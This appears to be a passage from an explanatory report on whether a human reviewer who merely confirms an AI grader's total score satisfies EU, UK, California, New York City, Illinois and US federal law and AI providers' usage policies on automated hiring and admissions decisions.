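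It is less clear whether the right to an explanation already applies. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so it may not apply yet. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act, which suggests that their users do not yet have a duty to explain. A cautious employer would answer a candidate's request anyway, since it needs the same information to check the score.

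Since February 2025, companies have had to ensure that employees who use AI systems understand them adequately, according to Legal 500. An engineer who reviews scores should therefore already have some training in how the grader works and where it fails.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

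The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. European regulators have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need an automated first sift. The customer-list company would find it harder to claim necessity, because it has 2,000 submissions and scoring the deciding criteria by hand would take an estimated 253 hours. Under the contract and consent exceptions, applicants can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

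Under the regulators' joint guidance on Article 22, an employer can't avoid these rules by having someone approve each result as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The engineer who only confirmed the total had the authority but never opened the submission, so the company's decision would probably still count as solely automated.

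The test applies to each decision separately. If staff carefully read the top of a ranked list and never open the rest, they have reviewed the people they invited but not those they rejected.

In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice considered whether an organisation makes a decision when it produces a score for someone else to use. A bank had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her probability of repaying a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would lose protection, because the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

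The same reasoning could apply to a testing company that sells scores to employers. An employer that rejects everyone below 70 clearly draws strongly on the score. It is less clear whether an employer does so if an engineer reads the submission and treats the score as a second opinion. The judgment doesn't set a threshold, so employers and testing companies should keep records of how often reviewers depart from the scores.

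Candidates can also request their data. In the 2017 Nowak case, about an accountancy exam, the Court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A model's comments on a memo are probably personal data too. Candidates can't use the right to correct personal data to change wrong answers after an exam, but the Court said they could use it if papers had been mixed up or pages lost. That would apply to a candidate whose memo never reached the model. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that providing a formula isn't enough.

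### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". They allow more of these decisions than before but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

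Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, involvement means that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input and take account of other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The available input includes the memo itself, so checking the arithmetic isn't enough.

A candidate who contests a rejection in the UK can expect a person to look at the work, but the rules don't require that person to score it blind.

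### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations define human involvement unusually precisely. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as human involvement under the text quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

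The engineer with the total of 65 fails the second part because she didn't look at the submission, which is relevant information. The company would therefore come under the rules. According to Ogletree Deakins, they give people a right to learn how the technology was used in a significant decision about them and, in some contexts, a right to opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

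An employer or school doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess someone's ability to do the job or course, and if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception fits work samples well, but a company relying on it would need evidence that its grader works, which is another reason to validate the grader. Applicants would keep their right to information.

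If the engineer does a proper review, the company's use falls outside the rules, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains. This gives the company a reason to review carefully, but the candidate loses the rights that would help her find out whether it did. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* objected to this narrowing of the rules and warned that companies might claim human monitoring "in name only". The three-part definition partly answers the objection, since nominal monitoring doesn't satisfy it. But the company is the first to judge its own review, and a candidate who receives no notice has little reason to question it.

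California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover even systems that merely assist a human decision, so they still apply to an employer whose reviewer checks the scores carefully. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

### Other American rules

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, depends on how much weight a score carries. It applies if an automated tool "substantially" assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, that happens in three situations:

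- The employer relies on the tool's score, classification or recommendation alone.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

If the company rejects everyone whose model-produced total is below 70, it relies on the score alone, even if a person checks the arithmetic. If the score counts for 40% and an interview scored by people counts for 60%, the law probably doesn't apply. The customer-list exercise is harder to classify because ordinary tests provide 60 of the 100 points and the model provides the rest. The company could argue that correct output, worth 40 points, outweighs each of the model's scores. A regulator could reply that the applicant receives one score, produced partly by a model, and that the company rejects people on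 that score alone.

An employer covered by the law must have an independent bias audit done within the year before it uses the tool and publish a summary. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and tell them in the notice how to request an alternative process, though it doesn't have to provide one. The law gives candidates no right to have a person check their score, so a candidate could receive every required notice and still have no way to correct the missed tests.

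Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring. Employers must also give notice that they use AI in hiring. The statute sets no standard for a human reviewer.

Colorado went further in its 2024 AI Act, which would have given people the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed the act until 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it. Employers should rely on the current statute, because the duties described in older guides may have changed.

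Federal law concerns the test more than the reviewer. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, if a selection method disproportionately excludes people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, the employer must show that the method is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer people. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it didn't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

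The employer has to justify each requirement that causes a disparity, and a reviewer who approves every total does not help with that. A task such as merging two customer lists is easy to defend as job-related for a programmer who will do similar work, but a point deducted for grammar in the memo may be harder to justify.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

An employer that uses a commercial model also agrees to its provider's terms. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats hiring tools and the scoring of admissions tests as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the content or decision before it becomes final, and the organisation must disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic limits these requirements to outputs that reach consumers. It is unclear whether a rejected applicant counts as a consumer of the employer's internal grading tool, so the requirements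 may not apply to the employer.

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including education and employment, "without human review". The policy doesn't define review, so the engineer who confirmed the total could claim to meet its wording, though hardly its purpose. Both companies revise their policies, so an employer should check the current versions before relying on either.

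These policies give applicants little direct help because they are terms between the provider and its customer, and applicants have no obvious way to enforce them.

### Would confirming the total be enough?

| Rule | Does it cover rubric scoring? | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the person scored can demand | Is confirming the total enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for hiring, admissions and grades that count; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system; remain aware of automation bias | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Very unlikely |
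| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision is significant and solely automated | Consider the relevant data and change the decision | Usually human intervention and a chance to contest | No |
| UK data protection law | Yes, on a similar test | Weigh all the input and depart from the score | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | No |
| California privacy rules | Yes, without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information and change the decision | Information and, in some contexts, an opt-out | No |
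| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if the score carries enough weight | No standard for reviewers | Advance notice | Makes no difference |
| Illinois | Yes, for hiring | No standard for reviewers | Notice and a claim for discrimination | Makes no difference |
| US Title VII | Yes, for hiring | No standard for reviewers | A claim for discrimination | Makes no difference |
| Anthropic's policy | Possibly, if the output reaches consumers | Review the decision as a qualified professional | Disclosure that the organisation uses AI | Probably not |
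| OpenAI's policy | Yes, for high-stakes decisions | Carry out a "human review", undefined | Nothing directly | Perhaps, on the wording alone |

Of these rules, only OpenAI's policy could easily be read to allow an engineer to just confirm the total scores. If the review is inadequate, the company may have made a decision that the GDPR did not allow it to automate. In the UK and California, the company can still make the decision, but it must give the candidate the information and other rights that apply to automated decisions.

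The company needs more than the engineer's name beside a total to show that she actually reviewed the work. The locked record of the levels she assigned before seeing the AI's scores would show that she had opened it. If she changes nothing in 500 reviews, the AI grader may be excellent, or she may be approving whatever it produces. Giving her a few control submissions with deliberately wrong scores would help the company find out which.
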